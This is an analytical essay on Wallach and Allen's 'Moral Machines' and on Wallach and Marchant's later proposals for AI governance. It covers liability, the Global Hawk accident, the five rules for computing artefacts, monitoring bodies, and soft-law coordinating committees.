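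Regulators responded by introducing "circuit breakers" rather than asking for more ethical trading programs. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that if a share's price moves by 10% within five minutes, US exchanges must stop trading in it for the next five minutes. A circuit breaker does not need to identify the cause of a price swing, but it gives people time to look for one, which partly answers the complaint that human supervisors are too slow. Paul Kanjorski, who chaired a House subcommittee on capital markets, wanted more done to rein in high-speed traders' algorithms, and Fortune complained ten months after the crash that there was still no system to prevent another.

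On 1 August 2012, nine days after the fictional disaster, an automated program made millions of unintended trades on the US stock market. Wallach and Allen (2012) posted the news on their blog the next day. This, too, was a financial accident with no deaths, and it started no general argument about autonomous machines, so the prediction had failed by the date Wallach and Allen had set.

If the prediction's deadline is ignored, the closest case up to 2026 is probably the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights the control software received a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The number of deaths matches that in the invented disaster, and in both cases a program acted on bad information. But the 737 MAX software followed a simple rule that its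 designers had chosen, and the pilots could in principle have switched it off. Governments grounded the aircraft but did not debate whether to ban autonomous machines. The US aviation regulator had left much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees, just as the fictional SEC let the banks vouch for their programs.

### Six strategies, and why a halt was not among them

A month before the book appeared, Wallach and Allen (2008) listed six ways to limit the harm that robots and computers might do and rated how likely each was to succeed. *New Scientist* ran a version of the list in November. Some commentators misread it as a claim that these simple strategies were enough to build a moral machine.

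| Strategy | Rating | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Keep machines out of any situation where the results of their actions are unpredictable | Extremely low | Engineers already build systems that they cannot fully predict, and customers want them |
| Keep dangerous weapons away from them | Too late | Cruise missiles and Predator drones already exist |
| Program them with rules, such as Asimov's laws | Moderate | Rules work in narrow settings, but they conflict, and a robot might take a surgeon with a knife for an attacker |
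| Program them with one principle, such as the greatest good for the greatest number | Moderate | The principle might favour killing a healthy patient for organs, and the calculations need enormous knowledge |
| Educate them like children | Promising | This needs technical breakthroughs |
| Give them empathy, emotions and the ability to read social cues | No separate rating | These would improve the three strategies above but could not ensure safety alone |

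The strategies in the first two rows are limits that people would impose on machines, and they get the worst ratings. The other four are ways to design machines. Inspection, licensing, accident reporting and recall do not appear, although governments already used them for cars, aircraft and medicines.

The ratings also measure different things. Keeping machines in predictable situations would work very well if people did it, and it scores badly only because Wallach and Allen thought they would not. Teaching a robot like a child scores well because it might be technically possible, whether or not any company would pay for it. If it were expensive, it might also score badly on whether people would do it.

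The strategy scored low partly because they worded it so broadly. It covers all computers and robots, so they reasoned that adopting it would mean stopping further development immediately. Applying it to one machine at a time is routine, as Danielson's lift shows. They made a similar allowance for weapons, as they thought it might still be possible to restrict which ones a robot carries and when it may use them.

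Wallach and Allen had several reasons for thinking a general halt impossible. Governments and companies in South Korea, Japan, Europe and the United States were putting millions of dollars into the research. South Korea wanted a robot in every home by 2020 and was developing armed robots with Samsung to guard its border with the North. Forecasters expected the market for home and service robots to be twice the size of the industrial robot market by 2010 and four times its size by 2025. Military planners hoped to lose robots instead of soldiers. Wallach and Allen knew that some critics wanted to give up potentially dangerous technologies, and they agreed that a technology is easier to change before it becomes entrenched. But they pointed out that its effects are hard to predict until many people use it, and by then people are profiting from it.

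From this they concluded that anyone with a stake in the technology had to take on the task of building moral decision-making into it. Wallach wrote in 2009 that either builders must give autonomous systems moral faculties or we must stop the systems from spreading into ever more activities. There are many options between these two. The circuit breakers stopped trading for five minutes at a time without closing the stock market, and South Africa withdrew 48 guns during its inquiry without giving up artillery. Commercial pressure may well defeat a ban on robots, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody can pause one dangerous product.

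### The policy chapter

The last chapter of *Moral Machines* has three parts. The first is about the singularity and whether very intelligent machines would be friendly to people. The second is about liability, moral agency and rights. The third, "Embrace, Reject, or Regulate", is about public policy. Wallach often used that phrase about new technologies in general, including those that enhance human faculties. He read from the chapter in December 2008 at a colloquium in Florida on the law of "futuristic persons", and Wallach (2010) is the published version of the talk.

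Wallach and Allen began the policy section by arguing that ideas about how intelligent or moral robots are would have some influence on policy, but that political factors would do more to determine who is accountable, whether robots get rights, and whether governments regulate or outlaw some kinds of research. They thought accountability "tricky but manageable", and explained why with an example from Peter Norvig, Google's director of research.

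Norvig imagined robots driving half the cars on US highways and road deaths falling from about 42,000 a year to 31,000. Would the companies that sell the cars be rewarded, or would they face ten thousand lawsuits over deaths blamed on the robot drivers?

The figure of ten thousand deaths might come from assuming that people and robots drive equally far and that each death is clearly caused by one or the other. Human drivers caused 42,000 deaths when they drove all the cars, so they would cause 21,000 if they drove half. If total deaths fell to 31,000, robots would account for the other 10,000, making them less than half as deadly as human drivers. The change would save 11,000 lives a year, but nobody could identify the people saved. The 10,000 people killed in robot cars would be identifiable, and their families could sue the manufacturer. Blame that used to be spread over thousands of individual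 drivers and their insurers would fall on a few manufacturers.

Wallach and Allen replied that any new technology faces this problem. A new drug may reduce deaths from heart disease overall and still kill some patients through side effects, and its maker will face lawsuits. They expected some claims against robot makers to have merit, and trusted existing laws, regulations, insurance policies and court precedents to protect companies from frivolous ones. They also expected companies to ask legislatures for more laws to help manage their liability.

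Rough figures make this confidence plausible for cars. If each of the 10,000 deaths cost the makers $1 million, the bill would be $10 billion a year. Spread over 125 million robot cars, it comes to $80 a car, which the price or an insurance premium could absorb. (The cost of a claim and the number of cars are invented.)

Wallach and Allen's comparison with drugs also supports oversight before sale, though, which is more than their argument needed. A drug company has to show a regulator that its product is safe and effective before selling it, and the courts then deal with whatever harm remains. Existing liability law works for drugs partly because this oversight comes first. Wallach and Allen were also describing how the law protects companies, not whether it compensates the injured.

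The disaster they describe would test the law much harder than Norvig's cars do. A passenger's widow could sue the airline that owned the executive jet, and the airline would blame the emergency landings. Homeland Security would point to the blackout, and the power company to the price of oil. The bank's software started the chain of events, but a court might well decide that nobody at the bank could have foreseen a collision over Chicago.

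A reader commenting on a later column, *The Future of Moral Machines* (Allen, 2011), made a more cynical prediction about liability. The reader, who claimed to have run an engineering department for more than thirty years, wrote that corporate lawyers and public relations consultants, not engineers and philosophers, would decide all of this. They would ask how a product affects the company's exposure to lawsuits, how to reduce that exposure cheaply, and how the public's reaction would affect sales. If the reader is right, liability rules could be among the strongest influences on how a machine behaves.

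Danielson had made much the same point in his review. Wallach and Allen treated accountability as a question that arises after the event and does not obviously help with the main technical task of building machines that weigh their effects on others. Danielson answered that rules of responsibility can determine what engineers build, and gave the example of the "black boxes" that record data before a crash. Aircraft carried them, and trucks increasingly did, because a fleet's owner may want to know what the driver was doing. Few private cars had one at the time, since drivers who own their cars have little reason to install a device that could provide evidence against them.

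Wallach later moved towards this view. In a 2011 article he wrote that those who design, market and deploy complex systems should not escape responsibility for what the systems do. In a talk some years later, he suggested that a system's design specification should establish who will be responsible if it fails. A company that has to name the responsible party in advance may avoid a design for which it would take the blame, and Wallach hoped this would also steer companies away from systems that are opaque or hard to control. This demands more than trusting existing law, and somebody would still need to check that the named party exists and can pay.

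### Bans before rights

Wallach and Allen expected that more sophisticated robots would also lead to political debate over whether a robot itself could be liable for damage and whether it deserved rights. They considered both questions futuristic compared with the rest of the book.

On liability, Wallach and Allen considered whether legal punishments could apply to robots. Pain punishes only something that can feel it, imprisonment works only if the robot values freedom, and a fine requires it to own property. They argued that a reader who believes machines will never meet these conditions can still accept the case for artificial moral agents, because a chess program can win a tournament without deserving credit. In the talk, Wallach warned that society might start treating machines as responsible without ever deciding to, for instance through no-fault insurance, which pays victims without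 determining who was to blame.

They expected robots to gain rights slowly, much as animals had gained protections, with long disagreement about when a machine qualified. Rights might begin with rules on how researchers may treat robots. Marriage could also come up early, because a human would have a direct interest in it. A robot spouse might then be able to claim the right to inherit property or make medical decisions for an incapacitated partner. But they asked how anyone could tell whether a robot that begged in a plaintive voice not to be switched off meant it.

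*Moral Machines* predicted that legislatures would face demands to restrict AI research or ban sophisticated systems long before any of this. The public was anxious about what new technologies would do to human identity and community, and people act on fear of a machine sooner than on sympathy for one. The predicted order was right, at least for weapons, since campaigners were calling for a ban on armed robots by 2013.

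Wallach and Allen saw the main difficulty for legislators and judges as telling the social problems that need action from fears based on speculation. The worry is reasonable, but the passage provides no test for telling them apart and names no agency that would apply one. Wallach's later proposal for a monitoring body partly filled this gap. A test would have helped Wallach and Allen too, since the disaster they predicted was speculative in 2008 and they still wanted people to act on it.

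### Handing responsibility to the machine

Wallach and Allen thought a particularly pressing objection to moral machines was that people would use them to abdicate responsibility. A hospital that buys a robot nurse with an ethics module can tell a patient's family that the robot made the decision, and the manufacturer can say that the robot learned its behaviour at the hospital. These excuses become more convincing as the machine appears to reason better.

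Allen and Wallach returned to the objection in a 2011 book chapter, "Moral Machines: Contradiction in Terms or Abdication of Human Responsibility?", and discussed it again about a decade later in a Carnegie Council podcast, *Any progress in building moral machines with Colin Allen*. Allen recalled that the chapter addressed about half a dozen criticisms, and that he and Wallach thought their earlier book had already dealt with all but one. In that remaining criticism, Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, asked why they concentrated on autonomy when people usually set the agenda for machines and assign them their roles. In her view, designers should focus on getting the whole arrangement of people and machines right.

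Both men came to accept much of this. Wallach described a cycle that Johnson's approach might help to break. When a mixed system fails, people often blame the human operator, because humans are supposed to adapt to whatever the machine does. The usual remedy is to give the machine more autonomy. That makes its actions harder to predict, so the operator makes new mistakes, and the case for even more autonomy seems stronger.

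Allen gave an example of how people adapt without noticing. Google once ran an online game in which users drew simple pictures and a neural network tried to guess what they were. A friend told him the program got better as she played. The program was not learning, but after each round it showed her drawings it had recognised, and she had begun to draw like them.

Allen agreed with Johnson only in part, and he continued to defend the word "autonomy". Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant reserve it for the capacity to reflect on one's own reasons and act on them, which Allen accepted that machines lacked. He used the word in a more modest sense, for machines acting without anyone checking each decision. People don't usually leave a small child unwatched for long, but they do leave machines to act this way, and that is a problem whether or not we call it autonomy.

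His later work gave people more of the responsibility. With his colleague Brett Karlan, he looked for safeguards for each of five stages in a product's life, from idea through design, programming and marketing to everyday use. Pilots have to train before they fly a complex aircraft, and he asked why buyers of partly self-driving cars do not have to use a simulator to practise handling situations where the software is likely to fail. He suspected that neither the companies nor the drivers wanted such a requirement.

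Allen and Karlan also criticised Delphi, a program that researchers put online in 2021 to give moral verdicts on situations that users typed in. It condemned mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children, and it could be led to approve of genocide if the act saved enough lives. Newer language models do far better on such prompts. The developers' reaction is more relevant to abdication. Within weeks they had added disclaimers and required visitors to accept the terms by ticking three boxes, which moved some of the responsibility for Delphi's answers to its users.

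Some experimental evidence now supports the objection. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) report a laboratory experiment on people who delegate decisions that affect others. Their results suggest that people can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person, which gives them a reason to hand over morally sensitive decisions. This counts against Allen's earlier guess that the phrase "artificial moral agent" would make users wary. But people might use either kind of machine, ethical or ordinary, to avoid guilt, so the results do not show that an ethical machine is worse in this respect.

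Allen put the burden of proof on the critics. Below his 2011 column, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy argued that wise people do not act by following a set of moral principles, so nobody should try to build machines that do. Allen replied that he would need a much more detailed case about the risks before he gave up on something more limited than full moral agency. In the column, which Wallach and Allen excerpted on their blog, he acknowledged the worry that talk of moral machines might reduce human autonomy and make it easier to go to war, but he thought people had oversold this kind of pessimism for centuries. That is a fair comment on pessimists in general, but not an answer to the specific claim that a company will use its machine as an excuse.

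Later critics have questioned the case for artificial moral agents. They rejected all the usual reasons for building them, which are that such machines are inevitable, that they will prevent harm and misuse, that the public will not trust other machines, that they will reason better than people, and that building them will teach us about human morality. Defenders have answered each point, and the dispute continues. *Moral Machines* relies most on the first two reasons. The argument from inevitability is plainly weak, because even if autonomous machines are bound to spread, machines with moral faculties may not be.

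Other critics question whether a machine can be moral at all. This criticism mostly does not apply to *Moral Machines*, since Wallach and Allen asked only for a working imitation of moral decision-making. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) argues from the halting problem, Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. A machine could fail that standard and still refuse to send a dishonest email. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that several authors use "artificial moral agent" in a weak sense borrowed from software engineering, where an agent is just a program that acts and raises no questions of responsibility or rights.

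On that reading, the machine cannot be blamed for anything, so the blame has to stay with people. Danielson had suggested dogs as a model in his review. We trust them to follow some rules under some temptations, and we hold their owners responsible for what the dogs do.

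## Wallach's proposals for a monitoring body and a coordinating committee

An autonomous system has many makers, sellers and users, so it can be hard to tell who is responsible for it. Wallach proposed two institutions relevant to this problem. One was a monitoring body that would check whether someone is responsible for each new system and whether a technology is close to becoming dangerous. He and Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, developed the other, a committee to coordinate the many groups that govern a technology.

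Wallach came to these ideas gradually. In his 2011 article "From Robots to Techno Sapiens", he held makers and sellers responsible for their systems but was still tentative about institutions. In the passage that Wallach and Allen (2012) posted on their blog as *Wallach Article on Law, Ethics and Robotics*, he wrote that it was unclear whether existing policy tools could manage the combined effect of several technologies. He thought there might be plenty of time to consider new tools if science kept to its present pace, but that planning was much more urgent if science was speeding up.

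On 6 March 2012, Wallach and Marchant presented a "Proposal for a Governance Coordination Committee" at a workshop in Arizona. Wallach described the monitoring body in a talk in May 2013, and he and Marchant published a chapter on the committee the same year. Another chapter by Wallach, *Ethics, Law, and Governance in the Development of Robots* (2014), ends by proposing more monitoring and oversight of the robotics and AI industry. He probably wrote it before 2014, since he consulted one of its web sources on 21 May 2012.

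### The Global Hawk accident

Wallach argued that responsibility for complex systems gets lost because nobody can fully predict what the systems will do and too many people contribute to them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had described the second difficulty in the 1990s as the problem of "many hands". Wallach's example was an accident involving a Global Hawk, a large unmanned US reconnaissance aircraft, which he took from David Woods and Erik Hollnagel's work on how people and machines operate together.

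*Innovative Development*, a study of the Global Hawk test programme, reports that on 6 December 1999 one of the aircraft cut short a flight because of the temperature in its avionics bay and returned to Edwards Air Force Base in California. Air traffic was heavy, so it had to use a secondary contingency plan for landing and taxiing. It landed without trouble, but nobody had validated the plan's taxi commands, which made the aircraft accelerate and turn right, as it would after take-off. It ended up in the desert with its nose in the sand. According to Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says*, the mistaken command was to taxi at 155 knots (about 290 km/h), and the damage came to $5.3 million.

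Liang (2000), in *Air Force*, reported that investigators blamed the accident on a software glitch, while *Innovative Development* attributes it to a failure of mission planning. The planning explanation is more useful because the aircraft followed its plan. Several groups had a part in that plan.

| Group | Part in the test programme |
|---|---|
| Ryan, the manufacturer | Led the planning and execution of test flights, with little experience of doing so for the Air Force |
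| The Air Force programme office | Kept liability for accidents and responsibility for contingency planning |
| The Air Force Flight Test Center | Handled safety on the test range |
| The 31st Test and Evaluation Squadron | At times did half of the mission planning, although no written agreement gave it a role |

Staff used a slow planning system on a fast schedule, working on five or more mission plans at a time. Members of the overworked squadron said afterwards that they had expected planning to break down. The contractors had known since bidding for that phase that the planning system needed much more money, but the programme put off the expense.

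After the accident, the Flight Test Center refused to guarantee safety unless it took charge of testing. Senior generals had to settle the dispute, and the centre took over on 7 February 2000. Some participants thought its more structured methods might have prevented the accident, while others complained about the extra rules and bureaucracy that followed.

The example supports Wallach's worry, but it also shows how little formally assigning responsibility can achieve. A monitor who asked in November 1999 whether anybody was responsible for contingency plans would have received a good answer, the programme office. The useful question was who had tested each plan, and the monitor would also have had to ask the squadron, which the agreement did not mention.

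### Laws that come late

Even where a responsible party exists, a victim usually needs a law to hold it to account, and laws tend to come after the technology. Marchant had co-edited a book on this problem with Allenby and Herkert, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (2011). Lawyers already knew the idea. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) examined the common image of law racing to keep up with technology, and noted that not every technology leads to lawsuits.

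Marchant and Wallach blamed the delay partly on incentives. Legislators want economic growth as well as safety, so they put off new rules until something, often a disaster, forces them to act, and then they write rules against that disaster. Regulatory agencies have limited resources and worry about being held responsible for new kinds of harm. By 2015 Marchant and Wallach were also arguing that rule-making was slowing down while technology sped up.

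Acting early is also difficult, because nobody can predict a technology's social consequences while it is still easy to change. Wallach and Allen had already noted this problem, which David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Wallach answered that there are "inflection points" before a technology becomes too entrenched. In an interview with Yale's news service (Shelton 2016, *Shaping tomorrow's smart machines*), he described them as windows of opportunity in which a small adjustment leads to a very different outcome. He warned that they open and close quickly.

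The hope behind this is that at some moment people will know enough to act and still be able to do so easily. Under Collingridge's dilemma, there may be no such moment. But late control is sometimes easier than the dilemma implies. Automated trading was well established by the 2010 Flash Crash, and regulators still imposed circuit breakers on it within months.

In 2011 Wallach compared technology to an economy, which can stagnate or overheat, and wrote that the central role of ethics, law and policy was to modulate technology's pace. He also argued that developers who disliked oversight had a reason to accept it, because if they compromised on safety and caused a disaster, the public reaction might hold back their field in irrational ways.

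### The monitoring body

Wallach presented his proposal for a monitoring body on 20 May 2013 at a conference in Arizona on the governance of emerging technologies. His slides, *Engineering for Responsibility* (Wallach, 2013), start from the principle that a human agent, a person or a company, is responsible for the harm that any deployed technology causes. Increasingly autonomous robots threatened to weaken this principle, and he wanted to limit this through both engineering design and social arrangements.

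Oversight was one of those arrangements. The body would make two checks:

- *Responsibility*: whether anyone has established lines of responsibility for each new system that is going into use.
- *Thresholds*: whether a technology is about to cross a threshold that poses serious danger.

Checking responsibility means examining one product at a time, and a competent lawyer with access to the contracts could do much of it. Checking thresholds requires researchers who know what laboratories are about to achieve, because it means forecasting the progress of a whole field. A body that checked only responsibility could approve every product and miss the danger they created together.

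Wallach didn't define a dangerous threshold or suggest a way to measure how close one was. The clearest example in his talk was a machine that decides to kill without human approval, but he wanted a presidential order for that instead of monitoring. He also didn't say who would sit on the body. Members from industry would know the most about new systems but would also gain the most from approving them. Academics and campaigners would be more independent, but they might not learn of a system until it went on sale.

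The slides also leave out what would happen if the body found a problem. It could presumably publish the finding, or warn a legislature or an agency with legal powers. The proposal gave it no power to force a company to disclose a system, name a responsible person, delay a sale or compensate a victim. It could not have started work unless companies told it what they were about to deploy.

### Five rules for computing artefacts

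The talk did include a standard for the responsibility check, in the form of five rules that Wallach had helped to draft. Davis, Miller and Wolkenstein (2011), in *The rules*, trace them to a workshop on pervasive and autonomous information technology in March 2010. Keith Miller, a computer scientist, began a short document that he jokingly called a manifesto. By May the people working on it included Wallach, Allen, Moor, Nissenbaum and Deborah Johnson, who had criticised Wallach and Allen's emphasis on autonomy. The first version had two principles, and version 27 had five rules. In substance they are:

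1. Whoever designs, develops or deploys a computing artefact is morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. Others who do the same, or who knowingly use it as part of a sociotechnical system, share this responsibility.
2. Nobody's responsibility shrinks because more people become involved. Each person must answer for what the artefact does after deployment, as far as that person could reasonably foresee it.
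3. People who knowingly use an artefact are morally responsible for how they use it.
4. To design, develop, deploy or use an artefact responsibly, people must make a reasonable effort to consider the sociotechnical systems around it.
5. People who design, develop, deploy, promote or evaluate an artefact should not deceive its users about it, its foreseeable effects or those systems, whether openly or by implication.

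A sociotechnical system is an artefact together with the people, customs, laws and infrastructure around it, so rule 4 fits Johnson's view of what designers should attend to.

Rule 2 is the answer to the problem of many hands. If a hundred engineers build a system, each is fully responsible for whatever he or she could have foreseen, rather than for a negligible one per cent of the whole. On the Global Hawk, this would cover the people who wrote the taxi commands, the office in charge of contingency planning, and whoever decided to postpone spending on a better planning system.

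The word "foreseeable" is a weak point, since Wallach was worried about systems whose behaviour nobody can foresee. A manufacturer could accept all five rules and then say it couldn't have foreseen what its learning robot did. The best reply is that someone who releases an unpredictable machine can at least foresee surprises, and that rule 4 requires an effort to think about where they might happen. But foreseeing that something will go wrong is much less specific than foreseeing a particular injury, and the difference may matter to a court.

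The rules are also moral, and no tribunal enforces them. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, counted more than 50 signatories from nine countries and noted that most software developers disclaim all warranties even when customers use a program as intended. Davis and colleagues acknowledged questions about the rules' authority, since the rules were not exactly a professional code.

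"Everyone involved" is also of little help to an injured person, because a claim for damages needs a particular defendant. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, which came out of another project on these problems, calls for assigning appropriate responsibilities to the people who operate such systems, and for practices that support the assignment. A monitoring body would have needed something similar in addition to the five rules.

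### An imagined care robot

An illustration shows how the two checks might have worked. The robot and all the figures here are invented.

For example, a company might plan to sell care homes a robot that lifts residents out of bed, watches over them at night and decides when to wake a nurse. The robot learns from experience, so if nurses keep dismissing one kind of alarm, it raises that alarm less often. The monitoring body would ask who would be held responsible for each likely harm.

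| Harm | Position of the parties | Is anyone answerable? |
|---|---|---|
| The lifting arm breaks and drops a resident | The manufacturer guarantees the arm | Yes |
| A nurse lifts someone above the weight limit | The home trains its staff and accepts liability for them | Yes |
| The robot has learned to ignore a resident who often calls out | The manufacturer blames the nurses' habits, and the home blames the design | No |
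| A supplier's update makes the camera miss falls in dim light | The supplier's duties ended on delivery, and the manufacturer did not test the update | No |

Under the five rules, the manufacturer can't avoid responsibility in the third case. Nurses in any busy home dismiss alarms, so a designer could easily foresee what the robot would learn from them. Before the robot goes on sale, the body could ask the manufacturer to accept liability for learned behaviour and updates. A manufacturer that agreed would have good reason to limit what the robot can learn.

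For the threshold check, suppose that in trials the robot fails to wake a nurse when it should have done so once in every 1,000 nights:

missed calls per year = number of robots × 365 ÷ 1,000

With 200 robots in use, there are 73 missed calls a year. Nurses on their rounds notice nine in ten of these, leaving about seven unnoticed. When the company has sold 5,000 robots, there are 1,825 missed calls a year, and the nurses overlook about 180. Then the homes decide the robots are reliable enough to do without night nurses, and nobody notices any of the 1,825 missed calls until morning.

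The robot's capabilities do not change in this story. The danger grew because of sales and staffing, so a monitor that tracked only what robots can do would not have seen the threshold approaching. To see it, the monitoring body would need the homes' night rotas, which the homes would have no duty to hand over. If the body found out anyway, it could warn families and legislators, but the company could keep selling the robot.

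### The governance coordinating committee

The day after Wallach's talk, he and Marchant proposed a more developed institution at the same conference. In the abstract of *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2013), they proposed a coordinating committee for each emerging technology. Each committee would act as an "issue manager" that coordinates existing rules, finds gaps and overlaps between them, and gives the public and the media a single point of contact. They suggested a trial in robotics or synthetic biology. Marchant and Wallach (2013) also published a book chapter under the same title.

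In their 2013 presentation slides, Marchant and Wallach sum up the committee's work as monitoring, managing and modulating. The committee would follow the whole field and flag problems that no rule covered. It would persuade companies, agencies, scholars and campaigners that cooperating was in their interest. It would also influence how fast the technology developed.

They gave more detail two years later in *Coordinating Technology Governance*, in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. A committee on drones, for example, might notice that the Federal Aviation Administration would not deal with privacy and surveillance. It could then consult industry, legislatures and advocacy groups about who should handle those matters and who should pay.

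| Matter | Abstract and slides of 2013 | Article of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One committee for each technology | The same, with a council where the committees compare notes |
| Use of law | Avoid regulation where possible | Propose laws only if every other solution is impossible or insufficient |
| Leadership | An open issue | Respected people, such as retired leaders of industry, government, the military or academia |
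| Funding | An open issue | Legislation, a foundation, or a mix of public and industry money; industry alone is a poor choice |
| Accountability | An open issue | Still open, though a steering committee of interested groups would help |
| First trial | Robotics or synthetic biology | AI and robotics, or synthetic biology |

The proposed committee had its name by March 2012 and its main tasks by May 2013, before the wider public alarm about AI, although Wallach and Marchant dated their proposal to 2015 in a later paper.

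Their main evidence that a coordinator was needed came from nanotechnology. In the 2000s, several federal agencies, a think-tank project, university centres, standards bodies and campaign groups all worked separately on how to govern it. They produced more than a dozen significant voluntary schemes, but no one brought these together. The International Council on Nanotechnology, which published safety studies and an online guide to good practice, came closest to being a coordinator. Some campaign groups were reluctant to take part because its industry members each paid $50,000 a year. This history is good evidence that effort was wasted, but weaker evidence that people were harmed as a result or that a coordinating committee would have changed what the other groups did.

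The new design kept the threshold check. The committee would report on how far a technology had advanced, so that journalists and legislators could tell imminent harms from speculative ones. *Moral Machines* had identified the difficulty of telling them apart but had not offered a way to deal with it.

The slides leave the responsibility check out of the committee's tasks and even list "lowering liability" among its means of influence, presumably as a reward for companies that cooperate. Giving a company some protection in court for following good standards can be sensible. But Wallach had argued the day before that companies must not escape responsibility for their machines, and the committee would need to be careful about offering them relief from liability.

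### Why soft law came first

Marchant and Wallach wanted the committee to rely mainly on soft law, meaning standards, professional codes and similar rules that are not legally enforceable. Any group can write such rules without waiting for a legislature and revise them when the technology changes, and people who know the technology can take part. Marchant and Wallach also admitted that a company can ignore soft law, and that the public lacks the formal rights to take part that it has when an agency makes a regulation.

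They did expect the committee to apply some pressure. It could tell an industry to regulate itself and warn that it would otherwise propose laws and agencies, which were likely to be more bureaucratic. A legislature might be more receptive to such a proposal if it knew the committee had tried gentler measures first.

Whether the threat works depends on how likely the law is. A company that gets no other benefit from regulating itself will agree to it if

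cost of self-regulation < probability of a law × cost of complying with the law

If self-regulation costs a company $2 million and a law would cost it $10 million (both figures are invented), the company will agree to regulate itself only when it thinks the chance of a law is above 20%. Marchant and Wallach themselves say that legislators usually wait for a disaster before acting. The chance of a law is therefore lowest early on, before anything has gone wrong, which is when Marchant and Wallach most wanted the committee to have influence.

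### The objection that it would slow innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, wrote the most detailed criticism of the proposal in *Wendell Wallach on the Challenge of Engineering Better Technology Ethics* (2016), a review on the blog Technology Liberation Front. He defended "permissionless innovation", the policy of allowing experiments with new technology by default and dealing with problems as they appear. He thought Wallach was too inclined to slow things down and hold a discussion first. He argued that nobody can reliably tell in advance which innovations to slow, that people disagree about the values that should guide the choice, and that delay harms the people an innovation would have helped. He also found little evidence in Wallach's later book that the pace of change was making people's lives worse.

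He was milder about the committee itself. He said he would not oppose it in a coordinating role, and he welcomed the preference for soft law, but he had practical doubts. Determined opponents might dominate the committee and veto a technology, or established companies might dominate it and use it against newcomers. Several committees might claim the same field. Later developers might ask why they should follow old guidelines, and companies could move to countries that had none.

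The committee was also meant to speed up development. It could help coordinate research funding, encourage shared standards and test methods, or bring companies together when their patents blocked one another. Wallach also conceded that precaution can delay beneficial research and put a country at a disadvantage. These points only partly answer the objection, because he gave no rule for deciding when a technology is moving too fast. Thierer reasonably complained that Wallach never explained when governments should use binding law and when soft law is enough.

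Thierer suggested, as a rough test, that precautionary rules may be justified when a harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. This is more definite than Wallach's "thresholds", and a monitoring body could have applied it. However, a harm that is already probable and immediate is likely to come from a technology in wide use, which, as Collingridge argued, is hard to control by then.

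Wallach's and Thierer's approaches are also more compatible than their dispute suggests. For most harms, Thierer relied on remedies after the fact, such as product liability, contract law and class actions. Harm from the imagined care robot would probably fall into this category, since a missed call in one home is not a catastrophe. But a family can use those remedies only if there is somebody to sue, which Wallach's responsibility check was meant to ensure.

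In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), Thierer himself later called continuous communication and cooperation among countries, developers and professional bodies essential for preventing risks.

### The objection that it would have no power

Marchant and Wallach raised this objection before their critics did. In their 2013 slides, they listed authority and adequate influence among the unsolved issues, and ended by asking whether the idea was too complicated or "hopelessly naive". In 2015 they replied that governments and private institutions manage complicated solutions once they recognise the need, though often only after a tragedy. That is true, but it weakens their case considerably, because the committee was supposed to act before the tragedy.

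Three years later, Wallach and Marchant (2018) gave a better answer in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, which listed ways others could enforce soft law on the committee's behalf.

- The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own public commitments, on the ground that it has deceived consumers.
- A court can treat an accepted industry standard as the measure of reasonable care. A company that met the standard has a partial defence, and one that ignored it is easier to sue.
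- Governments and large companies can refuse to buy products that do not meet a standard.
- Liability insurers can require a programme of risk management as a condition of cover. Some already did so for companies that handled nanomaterials.
- Journals can decline papers, and funders can withhold grants, when researchers break a code of conduct.

These would give the committee real but uneven influence. The trade commission's method works only on companies that have made a promise, so it would not reach a company that signs no code. Journals and funders have much less influence over a manufacturer than over a university laboratory. Insurers and courts look more promising. The maker of the care robot would want insurance whether or not it cared about ethics, and an insurer that faced 1,825 missed calls a year would have its own reasons to ask about night nurses and demand the data.

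These enforcers can all act without the committee, but it could give them an agreed standard to use in place of a dozen competing ones. That would be useful, though an insurer or a court would still decide for itself whether to adopt the standard.

### From a national committee to an international congress

Marchant and Wallach first intended the coordinating committee for the United States. In February 2016, at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Wallach publicly called for a committee on AI and robotics and for a tenth of research funding in the field to go to studying its effects on society. That spring he began a project for an international version. By 2018 he and Marchant were proposing a global committee, either inside the United Nations or as a new organisation, with regional committees alongside it. They pointed out that companies and researchers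 from Europe, North America, Japan and South Korea dominated the existing discussions.

Wallach wanted to begin with a global congress that would set preliminary guidelines for algorithms whose workings are not fully transparent. These would cover when a learning system could be exempt from explanation requirements, what tests a risky system should pass, and where nobody should use an opaque system at all. In another article, *Techno sapiens, moral machines and the combinatorial impact of emerging technologies*, he still wanted both machines that make moral decisions, as one way to solve some of the problems of robots, and the committees, as a way to manage the broader impact of new technologies.

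The plan also appears in a draft report by the Hastings Center, a US bioethics institute that had held three workshops on AI. *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, edited by Wallach, recommends that industry, governments, international bodies and laboratories convene an International Congress for the Governance of AI by November 2019. The congress would start an international mechanism to monitor AI development and find gaps in oversight. As in 2013, binding law would come last, although the report describes some laws as necessary to deter dangerous practices and protect rights. The first planning meeting took place in New York in September 2018, while the UN General Assembly was in session.

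The proposals had little documented influence on governments. In a chapter for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, David Winickoff (2018) cited Marchant and Wallach among those who thought digital technology might be a turning point for technology governance, but he did not adopt their committee there. Winickoff had co-written a proposal in 2013 for an advisory committee on geoengineering research. Marchant and Wallach cited that proposal as similar to theirs, so the idea was already circulating among specialists.

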